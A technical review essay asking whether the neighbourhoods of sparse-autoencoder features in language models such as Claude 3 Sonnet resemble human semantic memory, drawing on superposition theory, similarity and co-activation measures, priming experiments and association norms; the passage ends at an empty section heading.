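# Whether feature neighbourhoods in language models mirror human semantic memory

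## What would it mean for model features to mirror human semantic memory?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and the results of its intermediate computations are long lists of numbers. Many interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent by splitting them into features, which are directions in the space of values the numbers can take. Each feature stands for something a person would recognise, such as a city, a programming error or a mood. Psychologists have spent far longer on a comparable problem in people. They study semantic memory, which is a person's general knowledge of words and concepts as opposed to memory of events, and they know a good deal about which concepts are closely linked in it. The question is whether a model's features are linked in the same way.

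In May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the organisation of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet "corresponds, at least somewhat, to our human notions of similarity". Its researchers had extracted millions of features from the model and could measure how close any two were. Near a feature for inner conflict they found features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22", and near one for the Golden Gate Bridge they found features for other San Francisco topics. They suggested that this organisation might explain Claude's skill at analogy. The technical paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), states that distance between features maps "roughly" onto relatedness between concepts. In both accounts the evidence is the researchers' own reading of a few neighbourhoods. They did not compare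 the distances with human similarity ratings or reaction times, so the evidence doesn't show how strong the correspondence is.

### Activations, features and superposition

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network produces a vector of activations, typically thousands of numbers long. Most of these numbers, called neurons, have no single meaning, because each one takes part in many concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore study directions instead of individual neurons. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among all the numbers. The usual hypothesis is that the activation vector is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

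The definition of a feature is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. It tentatively favours the third. In practice, most later work treats a feature as a direction that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. This definition is workable, but it complicates a comparison with human semantic memory, because researchers who keep only the features they can name have already selected partly for human semantics.

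A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model has far more than *n* things to represent. It can fit more in by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives about the smallest possible example, three colours in two dimensions. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, a pure red also registers as minus half a green, a false reading called interference. The network can remove it with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as long as green is not also present.

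Superposition is useful when features are rare, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 90 per cent sparsity, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. High dimensions also help, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a non-zero inner product with at least one other, and some decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to within a small error.

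This picture gives no reason for related features to be neighbours. If anything, it predicts the opposite, because a network can reduce interference by spreading its features as far apart as possible. The neighbourhoods that Anthropic found therefore need another explanation. Prieto and colleagues look for one in features that occur together, whose overlap can help the network instead of hurting it.

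### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody hands the researcher a list of feature directions. The usual way to estimate them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector **x** and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

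Because of the ReLU, the strength is zero unless **x** points far enough along **w**ᵢ. A feature whose strength is above zero is active. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each **d**ᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature *i* adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two parts, averaged over many activations:

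$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The squared error is smaller when the SAE reconstructs its input more accurately. The other term penalises feature strength, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. It multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's decoder direction because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared error.

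Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token in each SAE. The rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

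The SAE's loss has no term for meaning or for where decoder directions should lie relative to one another. Any neighbourhoods must come either from the model or, as a by-product, from the pressure for sparsity, and it is not obvious which. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model really works with and "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned. Few others are so strict, but the distinction is sound, because an SAE feature and its neighbours are all estimates of what the model uses.

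### Three measures of closeness

Cosine similarity compares two decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A, \mathbf{d}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_A \cdot \mathbf{d}_B}{\|\mathbf{d}_A\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_B\|}$$

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. A feature's neighbourhood is the set of features with the highest cosine to it. How high is high depends on the number of dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, supplies a yardstick: random directions in *D* dimensions have cosines of the order of 1/√*D*. For 2,500 dimensions that is 0.02, and even the nearest of 16,000 random directions would reach only about 0.08. A cosine of 0.3, which sounds feeble, would be very far from chance. (The yardstick is a little generous to the features. Real decoder directions bunch along some axes more than others,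 as Li, Michaud and colleagues found in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), so unrelated ones can score above the random level.)

Co-activation has nothing to do with geometry. Two features co-activate when both are active on the same token or in the same stretch of text. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of some 16,000 SAE features were active in each block. A record like that yields four counts for any pair of features. Suppose that in 1,000 blocks feature A is active in 50, feature B in 40, and both in 20:

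| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A inactive | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Two unconnected features with these frequencies would coincide in about 2 blocks, so 20 is a lot. The phi coefficient turns the excess into a correlation. It multiplies the two counts where the features agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

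$$\phi = \frac{20 \times 930 - 30 \times 20}{\sqrt{50 \times 950 \times 40 \times 960}} \approx 0.42$$

Simpler measures can be very misleading here. For instance, A and B agree in 95 per cent of blocks, but two unconnected features would agree in 91 per cent, almost all of them blocks where neither is active.

The conditional rate is the proportion of one feature's active blocks in which the other is also active. In the example, P(B|A), the rate for B given A, is 20/50 = 0.40, while P(A|B) is 20/40 = 0.50. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) includes this rate among its statistics for language-model features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses it on SAEs for visual data to test whether a general feature is active wherever a more specific one is. For example, "tennis" should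 be active wherever "tennis racket" is, but not necessarily the reverse.

However, a high rate does not prove that two features are related in meaning. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports a pair with a rate of 0.98 whose features represent quite different things. A rate that high can occur simply because one feature is active in 98 per cent of all blocks, so it scores about 0.98 given any other feature. Phi would be near zero for such a pair.

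Of the three measures, only the conditional rate has a direction; cosine and phi stay the same when A and B are swapped. They give each pair a single value, so they cannot capture the lopsidedness common in human associations. *CLAD* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites American data in which 69 per cent of people answer "canary" with "bird" but only 6 per cent answer "bird" with "canary". For "good" and "bad" the figures are nearly equal, at 75 and 76 per cent. Ranks recover some of the asymmetry, since "bird" could be the nearest neighbour of "canary" while "canary" comes fiftieth for "bird", but a study that correlates raw cosines with human associations loses it.

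### Bread and butter, bread and cake

Bread goes with butter because the two turn up together, on tables and in sentences. Psychologists call this associative relatedness. Bread goes with cake because both are baked food, and that is categorical relatedness. To measure association, researchers give people a cue word and ask for the first word that comes to mind; tables of the answers, with how often people give each one, are association norms. For categorical relatedness they look at shared properties. (Psychologists call those properties "features" as well, which invites confusion with directions in a model.)

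Some word pairs are related by association, some by a shared category, and some by both. *Associative and categorical priming in a word-picture paradigm* (Gao, Marberg and colleagues, 2026) gives king and crown as a pair related only by association, and fish and lion as two members of the category animals. According to *Associative Agreement as a Predictor of Naming Ability in Alzheimer's Disease*, pig and horse share a category but don't appear as associates in the norms. King and queen have both relations, as do cat and dog. Pairs with both are common because strongly associated concepts also tend to share more properties. Cat and dog are therefore nearly useless as a test, because a model could place them side by side on the basis of either relation. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in people by showing them a word and then a picture, with the two related by association, category,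 both or neither.

Co-activation is the closest thing in a model to association. Mangat, Taikh and colleagues (2026) describe an associative relation in *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* as one where the occurrence of one word predicts the other, which is nearly what a conditional rate measures. Associated words also tend to appear together in ordinary text. Lin and colleagues describe an early study in which words and their most common associates appeared together in a million-word corpus much more often than control pairs of the same frequency.

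Each of the three measures is a different kind of proxy for category. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between two reasons why features for bread and cake might lie close together. Their directions might share a component for something like "baked food", even if the two features were never active in the same passage, or they might be close because recipes and bakery menus list both foods.

### Four senses of "mirror"

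The claim that feature neighbourhoods mirror human semantic memory can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last:

1. Neighbouring features are related at all, by human lights.
2. Closeness ranks pairs as people do, so that the pairs people judge closer are closer in the model.
3. The kinds of link match: where human memory has associations the model has associations, and likewise for categories.
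4. Activation passes along the links as it does in human memory.

Anthropic's examples support only the claim that neighbouring features are related. Li and colleagues' counts also bear on this claim, because features with a higher cosine also had a higher phi, and groups of features that fire together matched groups by cosine far better than chance. But Prieto and colleagues got clusters of verbs, proper names and sports words from a small network that learned only which words appear together in passages of Wikipedia. If that is enough to produce related neighbours, finding them in a language model is weak evidence of any deeper likeness to people, since both may simply have learned from a world in which the same things go together.

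Comparing rankings requires graded human data, such as similarity ratings, association norms, or typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). Bolik and colleagues measured how much the SAE features active on a category word overlapped with those active on each of its members, and found the overlap essentially uncorrelated with human typicality. This result concerns which features are active together on a word, and the decoder directions could still match human typicality better.

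Much of the other evidence on ranking comes from dense activations or embeddings, which are the raw vectors before an SAE is applied, or from the words a model produces when a researcher prompts it for associations or similarity ratings. A model might give very human answers even if its internal layout is nothing like ours. Neither kind of evidence is about SAE features, so both need an extra argument before they count for or against feature neighbourhoods.

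To test whether the kinds of link match, researchers need word pairs related by association but not category, such as king–crown, and pairs related by category but not association, such as fish–lion. They also need someone to sort the neighbour lists by type of relation. A model could do well on ranking and still fail this test. If its neighbours were nearly all things that share a context, it would match association norms but miss the category links in human memory. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found evidence of these links in people. Pairs with a shared category and no association still produced priming, the faster or easier processing of a word after a related one, though less of it than pairs with both.

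A map of which features lie near each other cannot show whether activation passes between them. Psychologists call this process spreading activation, the theory that activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it. Superposition produces a similar-looking effect without any spreading. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.3, then switching one fully on immediately gives a reading of 0.3 along the other, simply because the directions overlap. Evidence of spreading would have to come from an intervention that turns one feature up and tests whether its neighbours become more active in later layers or on later tokens than they would after an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

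Priming-like behaviour in a model's output would not settle the question either. Even in people, as Mangat and colleagues explain, a related word can speed up recognition of the next one without any spreading activation, because the reader consciously expects the second word or checks afterwards whether the two fit. A model that assigns "nurse" a higher probability after "doctor" is predicting text as it was trained to, and several different mechanisms could produce that result.

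## How is human semantic memory organised, and how do we know?

Psychologists infer the links between concepts in human memory from behaviour. They time people's answers to very easy questions and collect the words that come to mind in response to other words. They can't measure the distance from bread to butter directly, the way a researcher can compute the cosine between two decoder directions in a language model. Several quite different theories of memory can explain most of the results, so it isn't obvious what a model would have to share with people to count as organised like them.

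### From a hierarchy to a network

In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store concepts in a hierarchy. They adapted the idea from a computer program Quillian had written to understand text. Canary links upward to bird, and bird to animal. Each property is stored at the highest level where it applies, so "is yellow" belongs to canary, "has wings" to bird and "can breathe" to animal. Storing each property only once saves space, which was scarce in the computers of the time. Langston points out in the lecture notes *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8* that the brain may not have the same shortage.

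In this hierarchy, a person confirming that a canary can breathe has to go from canary to bird and then from bird to animal, and each link should take time. Collins and Quillian showed people short sentences and timed how quickly they pressed a button for true or false. People were quickest to confirm that a canary is a canary, slower for "a canary is a bird" and slowest for "a canary is an animal". Response times also rose in the predicted order for the sentences about being yellow, having wings and breathing.

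Response times for other animals didn't fit the hierarchy. Langston notes that people confirm that a horse is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although the hierarchy should place mammal between the two. Typicality was a more general problem. People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, but in the hierarchy both are one link from bird. A link that is either present or absent can't represent the difference.

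Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replaced the hierarchy with a looser network in 1975. In their theory any concept can link to any other, the links vary in strength, and concepts that share many properties have many links between them. Robin can therefore be closer to bird than penguin is, and horse closer to animal than to mammal. Reading a word activates its concept. Activation then spreads along the links, weakening as it goes, and fades once the word has gone. A concept that is already partly active needs less additional activation to reach the threshold for recognition, so a person recognises its word sooner. The theory also includes a separate network for the words themselves, organised by spelling and sound and linked to the network of concepts.

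Because the theory lets links have any strength, a theorist can fit it to almost any set of reaction times after the fact. To test it, psychologists needed a measure of link strength that didn't depend on the reaction times they were trying to explain.

### Measuring priming

In a lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and decides as fast as possible whether it is a word. The task does not require the person to think about meaning. In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) showed high-school students two strings at once, one above the other. They took 48 pairs, such as bread–butter and nurse–doctor, from association norms and shuffled them to make unassociated pairs, such as bread–doctor and nurse–butter, so the same words appeared in both conditions. The nonwords were pronounceable strings such as "marb".

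Twelve students said whether both strings were words. Another twelve said whether the two strings were of the same kind, meaning both words or both nonwords. The average times for pairs of real words were:

| Task | Associated | Unassociated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are both strings words? | 855 ms | 940 ms | 85 ms |
| Are both strings of the same kind? | 1,055 ms | 1,172 ms | 117 ms |

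The students made no more errors on the associated pairs than on the others, so their faster responses were not due to carelessness. In the first task, 11 of the 12 students showed a difference in response time of more than 30 ms.

Meyer and Schvaneveldt considered two explanations and could not decide between them. Retrieving one word might excite neighbouring locations in memory, an idea that Collins and Loftus later developed. Alternatively, memory might resemble a magnetic tape, where nothing spreads but distant locations take longer to reach than near ones. Students answered "different" faster when the word was above the nonword than when it was below, which favoured the tape explanation. Both explanations assume that memory keeps associated words close together, and the experiment supports that assumption much better than it supports either mechanism.

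Most later experiments show the two words in succession, a prime and then a target. Psychologists try to exclude deliberate strategies, such as guessing the target in advance, because these reveal little about how memory is organised. They leave no more than about 250 ms between the start of the prime and the start of the target, or flash the prime too briefly for people to notice it. They may also include few related pairs, or ask for a decision on every word in a continuous stream so that people don't notice the pairing. Psychologists consider priming automatic if it still occurs under these conditions.

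### Is association or a shared category enough?

Meyer and Schvaneveldt drew their pairs from association norms, so their results don't show whether a shared category would have been enough to produce priming. Psychologists began to separate shared category from association in 1977, with mixed results. Lucas (2000), in *Semantic priming without association*, pooled 26 studies whose experimenters had made some attempt to exclude associated pairs. She expressed each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The studies contained 116 comparisons, and many also tested associated pairs separately.

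| Relation between prime and target | Example | Average *d* | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated | bread–butter | 0.49 | 73 |
| Related in meaning, not associated (all types) | | 0.25 | 116 |
| Same category | bronze–gold | 0.23 | 57 |
| Part of the same familiar situation | theatre–play | 0.27 | 3 |
| Instrument and action | broom–sweep | 0.55 | 5 |
| Similar shape, or object and visible property | snake–river | 0.05 | 10 |

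Priming without association is therefore real but small. Lucas calculated that an experimenter would need 188 participants to detect it reliably, compared with 72 for associated pairs, which explains much of the inconsistency in the results. In nine studies, she also compared pairs that had both relations with pairs related only in meaning. Adding the association raised *d* by about 0.24, roughly doubling the effect. The large figure for instruments and actions comes from only five comparisons.

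Most of Lucas's tests also suggested that the effect was automatic. It was no smaller at short intervals (0.23) than at long ones (0.17), and it remained when experimenters hid the prime (0.26). It dropped to 0.03 when people responded in under half a second, but Lucas was inclined to discount that result because most of the fast responses came from tasks in which people read the target aloud, and priming is always slight in those tasks.

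Psychologists who have reviewed the same experiments individually are more sceptical. Some experiments repeated their targets or used an unsuitable baseline, and a meta-analysis includes their results along with the sound ones. On the stricter reading, synonyms, antonyms and pairs such as broom–sweep prime automatically, but two printed words that merely share a category do not. The human link between bread and cake is therefore less secure than the contrast with bread and butter suggests, and a model whose features lacked that link would differ from humans on a weak effect.

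Association is even harder to test by itself, because people's associations are mostly meaningful. In a widely used set of American norms from 1964, about 24 per cent of cues and their most common answers were opposites, such as day and night. Another 14 per cent were synonyms, and a similar share belonged to the same category. Only about 5 per cent, such as mouse and cheese, fitted none of the usual relations. Experimenters who tried to use pure associates have ended up with pairs such as sheep–wool and knife–fork, which are also related in meaning.

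One way around this is to create new associations. In 1979 Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff had people study arbitrary pairs such as city–grass, and later found as much priming for these as for green–grass. Other psychologists could repeat the result only when people had both the time and a reason to deliberately use what they had studied. In one series of experiments, newly learned pairs produced priming only when people had spent five weeks learning the meanings of a few very rare words and pairing them with synonyms, so those pairs were also related in meaning. Evidence that association alone can prime automatically comes mainly from chains of associations, such as lion to tiger to stripes.

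### How noisy the measurements are

For decades experimenters chose a few dozen word pairs by hand and compared the averages of two or more groups. *The semantic priming project* argues that relying on this design alone can produce results that depend on the words chosen and don't generalise. The project therefore collected reaction times for 1,661 English target words, and found that people responded 23 to 25 ms faster on average after a related prime.

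*Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest dataset so far. It covers 25,163 participants in 19 languages and uses the same 1,000 word pairs in translation. Participants made a lexical decision on every word in a continuous stream. On average, they responded about 31 ms faster to a target after a related word than after an unrelated one. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations after correcting for each person's speed and variability. The average effect varied little between languages, from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations.

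The 31 ms average is a poor guide to the priming for any one pair. To test how reliable the scores for individual pairs were, Buchanan and colleagues split the data at random into halves, calculated each pair's priming in both, and correlated the two sets of scores. After a correction for the halved sample, the average reliability was 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Earlier estimates for the Semantic Priming Project were 0.17 to 0.33. In the new data, the reliability of individual people's scores was only 0.08, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a person who shows strong priming from one who shows little. Buchanan and colleagues estimated that reaching a reliability of 0.80 for pairs would require about 557 participants per word.

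These figures limit any comparison with a model, because random error can't be predicted. The highest correlation one should expect between a predictor and a set of measurements is the square root of the measurements' reliability. A reliability of 0.56 gives a ceiling of about 0.75, and the Semantic Priming Project's reliabilities give ceilings between 0.41 and 0.57. A correlation of 0.4 between feature distances and item-level priming could therefore be a poor result or nearly the best possible one, depending on the dataset.

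Noise probably also explains some apparent differences between languages. Slides by Buchanan (2024), *Priming is consistent but different across languages*, report priming in about 75 per cent of the 19,000 combinations of word pair and language, but only 32 of the 1,000 pairs showed it in all 19 languages. This small number does not show that priming fails to generalise, because if every pair had an independent 75 per cent chance of priming in each language, only about four would show it in all 19. Since 32 did, some pairs are more dependable than others. The 32 include dog–cat, garlic–onion, carbon–hydrogen and ketchup–mayonnaise.

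Most of the 32 pairs are opposites or things of the same kind. Buchanan and colleagues picked related words by the cosine between word vectors computed from film subtitles, without separating association from category, so we can't conclude from these pairs that shared category is what matters. Their dataset is very good for ranking pairs but of little use for telling the two relations apart.

### Association norms and property norms

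Free-association norms provide the independent measure of link strength that the network theory needed. The largest collection is Small World of Words, a volunteer project that runs in 20 languages (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026, *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*). Participants see a cue and type the first three words that come to mind. The English norms cover more than 12,000 cues, with answers from 100 people for each, and the German norms cover 5,877.

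The second and third answers are meant to uncover weaker links. For "brewery", 85 per cent of people answer "beer" first, so first answers alone reveal almost nothing else they know about breweries. But people sometimes respond to their own previous answer. When the cue is "sun", someone who has just typed "moon" is far more likely to type "star" next.

These volunteers don't represent people in general. About 71 per cent of the German participants were women, and 65 per cent of those who reported their education had a degree. Aeschbach and colleagues used a language model to correct the spelling of the last 2.8 per cent of answers. It would be better to reverse those corrections, which the dataset makes possible, before comparing the norms with language models.

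Raw association strength is the proportion of people who give a particular answer to a cue. It exaggerates the importance of words that people give in response to almost anything. Researchers often correct for this with positive pointwise mutual information, which compares how common an answer is for one cue with how common it is overall:

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(c,r)=\max\left(0,\ \log_2\frac{p(r\mid c)}{p(r)}\right)$$

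Suppose that 20 per cent of people answer "tiger" with "stripes" and 20 per cent answer "bank" with "money". If "stripes" makes up 0.1 per cent of all answers and "money" 1 per cent, the scores are 7.6 and 4.3, so the more distinctive answer scores higher. A cue's scores for every possible answer form a vector, and the cosine between two such vectors measures how similar the cues' associations are.

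Psychologists also collect property norms, usually called feature norms, by asking people to list what is true of a concept, such as what it looks like, what it is for and what kind of thing it is. Suppose people list four properties for canary and five for robin, with three in common. If every property counts equally, the cosine between the two lists is 3/√(4 × 5), or about 0.67. *Lexical-Semantic Development in Bilingual Toddlers at 18 and 24 Months* uses such cosines to choose related words for a priming experiment. Its related pairs, such as banana and apple, have an average cosine of 0.32.

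Property norms come closer to measuring shared category than association norms do, which mix together everything that makes one word bring another to mind. Similarity between property lists is calculated as a cosine, just as it is between the decoder directions of SAE features, but the two scales are different. A cosine of 0.32 between property lists therefore can't be equated with a cosine of 0.32 between SAE features.

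### Spreading activation as a random walk

Association norms make it possible to turn spreading activation from a metaphor into a calculation. Each word is a point in a network, and *P* is a table of the probabilities of moving from each word to each other word in one step. The simplest choice is the proportion of people who give the second word as an answer to the first. *P* gives the one-step links, *P*² the two-step routes, *P*³ the three-step routes, and so on. A number α between 0 and 1 makes each further step count for less. Adding up routes of every length gives:

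$$G = I + \alpha P + \alpha^2P^2 + \alpha^3P^3 + \dots = (I-\alpha P)^{-1}$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which stands for the activation of the starting word itself.

Suppose lion leads to tiger with probability 0.6, tiger leads to stripes with probability 0.5, α is 0.5 and there are no other links. Lion reaches tiger in one step, with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. It reaches stripes in two, with 0.5² × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.075. The full table is:

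| From | To lion | To tiger | To stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Tiger | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Stripes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Lion" activates "stripes" even though no link joins them directly. The table is also asymmetric, because no path leads from "stripes" back to "lion". Researchers usually measure similarity with the cosine between two rows, which is symmetric.

Indirect routes between words help predict how people judge meaning. Across seven sets of human relatedness and similarity ratings, a random-walk measure based on the English Small World of Words correlated with the ratings at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.64 for a measure based only on direct association strengths. The random-walk measure also used the PPMI correction, so not all of the improvement comes from the longer routes.

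The calculation predicts mediated priming, in which a prime speeds up a target that it reaches only through a third word, as "lion" reaches "stripes" through "tiger". The effect appears when people read the target aloud. In the experiments that tested both direct and mediated primes this way, direct primes sped up responses by about 23 ms on average and mediated primes by about 14 ms. Early lexical decision experiments seemed to show no mediated priming, but in that task people tend to check whether the two words go together, and the lack of an obvious relation between "lion" and "stripes" makes them slower to say that "stripes" is a word. In a continuous lexical decision task, even "mane", which leads to "stripes" only through both "lion" and "tiger", sped up responses by about 10 ms.

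Mediated pairs are among the best evidence for spreading activation because the two words have little in common beyond the chain that links them. They don't confirm the numbers in the example, where stripes receives 0.25 from tiger and 0.075 from lion, a steeper drop than the one from 23 to 14 ms. A higher α would narrow the gap, and in any case nobody knows exactly how activation translates into milliseconds.

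### Priming without links

McKoon and Ratcliff were among those who thought that nothing needed to spread. In compound-cue theory, which Ratcliff and McKoon put forward in 1988, a person holds the prime and the target together in short-term memory and compares the combination with everything in long-term memory. If the combination seems familiar, the person is quicker to say "word". One version calculates familiarity as

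$$F=\sum_k S(\text{prime},k)^{w}\,S(\text{target},k)^{1-w}$$

where *S* is the strength of the connection between a word and memory trace *k*, and *w* is the weight given to the prime. Multiplying the strengths means that a trace contributes most when it is strongly connected to both words. Take three traces, for lion, tiger and table. Let each word have a strength of 1 with its own trace, let lion and tiger have 0.5 with each other's, and let every other strength be 0.1. With *w* at 0.5, "tiger" after "lion" has a familiarity of about 1.51, and "tiger" after "table" only 0.86. The first combination wins without lion ever having activated tiger.

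The same formula allows some mediated priming, because the tiger trace is connected to both "lion" and "stripes". It has more difficulty with "mane" and "stripes", which need two intermediate words and so share no strong trace. McKoon and Ratcliff replied that mediated pairs have weak direct links that association norms are too coarse to detect. Lerner, Bentin and Shriki (2012), in *Spreading Activation in an Attractor Network With Latching Dynamics*, point to several findings against this explanation, but it is difficult to rule out because no set of norms can prove that a very weak link is absent.

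Attractor networks are an alternative model. They represent a concept as a pattern of activity over many artificial neurons, with no single unit for "lion" or "tiger". Learning makes each pattern an attractor, a stable state that the network settles into when its input is close to that pattern. Related concepts have overlapping patterns. Suppose lion differs from tiger in 20 units and table differs from tiger in 50. The network reaches tiger sooner from lion than from table because fewer units have to change. Attractor networks explain priming by this difference in time.

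This account resembles feature directions more closely than a network of linked nodes does, since relatedness is overlap in both. But it has trouble explaining mediated priming, because lion and stripes shouldn't overlap much, and overlap alone can't distinguish association from shared category. Some modellers dealt with association by training their networks on concepts in a regular order. When one concept often follows another in training, the network learns to make that transition faster, whether or not the two patterns overlap.

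Lerner and colleagues gave their artificial neurons a form of fatigue. After the network settles on a pattern, that pattern weakens and the network jumps to a related one without new input. These jumps imitate spreading activation, and in simulations they reproduced mediated priming. Reaction times alone are therefore unlikely to show which mechanism people use. Human-like priming in a model would leave the same uncertainty about the mechanism.

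### Can a geometric space hold human associations?

Overlap and distance are symmetric, but human associations often aren't, as with "canary" and "bird". Priming can be asymmetric too. Lerner and colleagues note that "stork" primes "baby" more than "baby" primes "stork", and that the weaker effect can disappear if the interval between the words is long enough.

Amos Tversky turned this into a general objection in 1977. Nearly everyone he asked preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China rather than the reverse. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C. In Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica resembles Cuba in location and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia had hardly anything in common. He proposed that people compare lists of properties, counting those that two things share and subtracting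 those that only one has. Similarity can then be asymmetric, because people can give more weight to one thing's distinctive properties than to the other's.

Thomas Griffiths, Mark Steyvers and Joshua Tenenbaum applied the objection to word association in 2007. People associate "asteroid" with "belt" and "belt" with "buckle", but not "asteroid" with "buckle". They also pointed to hub words such as "food" and "money", which people give in response to a great many cues, while most words are responses to very few. In two dimensions, no point can be the nearest neighbour of more than six others, so a low-dimensional map cannot represent a hub. They preferred a topic model, which treats each word as belonging to several topics with different probabilities. "Belt" can then belong to both astronomy and clothing without drawing the two topics closer together.

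How strong these objections are depends on the kind of space. The maximum number of points that can share a nearest neighbour rises very steeply with the number of dimensions, so a space with thousands of dimensions can contain hubs. The triangle inequality is also less restrictive when cosines are low. If asteroid and belt have a cosine of 0.8, and so do belt and buckle, the cosine between asteroid and buckle can't be less than 0.28. If the first two cosines are below about 0.71, the third can be zero or negative. Many neighbouring SAE features have cosines well below that, so the inequality rules out very little for them.

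Asymmetry doesn't go away in high dimensions, but a symmetric space can still produce it. One reply, from Carol Krumhansl in 1978, was that perceived similarity depends on how crowded the space is around each item as well as on the distance between them. Another is to treat word association as a choice among competitors, with the probability of each answer equal to its similarity to the cue divided by the total for all possible answers:

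$$p(B\mid A)=\frac{s(A,B)}{\sum_X s(A,X)}$$

Suppose canary and bird have a similarity of 0.6. If canary's similarities to all possible answers add up to 1, people will answer "canary" with "bird" 60 per cent of the time. Bird has many more close neighbours. If its similarities add up to 6, people will answer "bird" with "canary" only 10 per cent of the time, even though the similarity is the same in both directions.

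Feature directions could therefore contain everything needed to predict human associations even if their raw cosines matched the norms badly. However, the choice rule is an assumption about how people retrieve words, so adding it tests the rule and the geometry together. A fair test would apply the same rule to a simpler space, such as one built from word co-occurrence counts, and check whether the features still predict the norms better.

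## Why do related features end up close together?

The theory that a network spreads its features as far apart as possible comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. These are small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments the features are also independent, so the presence of one doesn't help predict the others.

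For a simplified network without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2$$

where **w**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *I*ᵢ is its importance. The first sum falls as the network represents more features at full length. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, so the best arrangement has as little overlap as possible. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. A ReLU changes the details, because it removes negative readings for free and so makes opposed directions cheap. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into opposed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

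Features in language are not independent, and Elhage and colleagues also tried pairs of features that were always present together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the trained networks represented the members of each pair as perpendicular directions. With three pairs, there was no room for this, and the members of each pair lay side by side. When the features were also frequent, each pair merged into a single direction. In these models, co-occurring features become neighbours only when there is too little space to keep them perpendicular. Yet Li and colleagues found that SAE features active in the same texts do tend to lie close together.

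### When overlap helps

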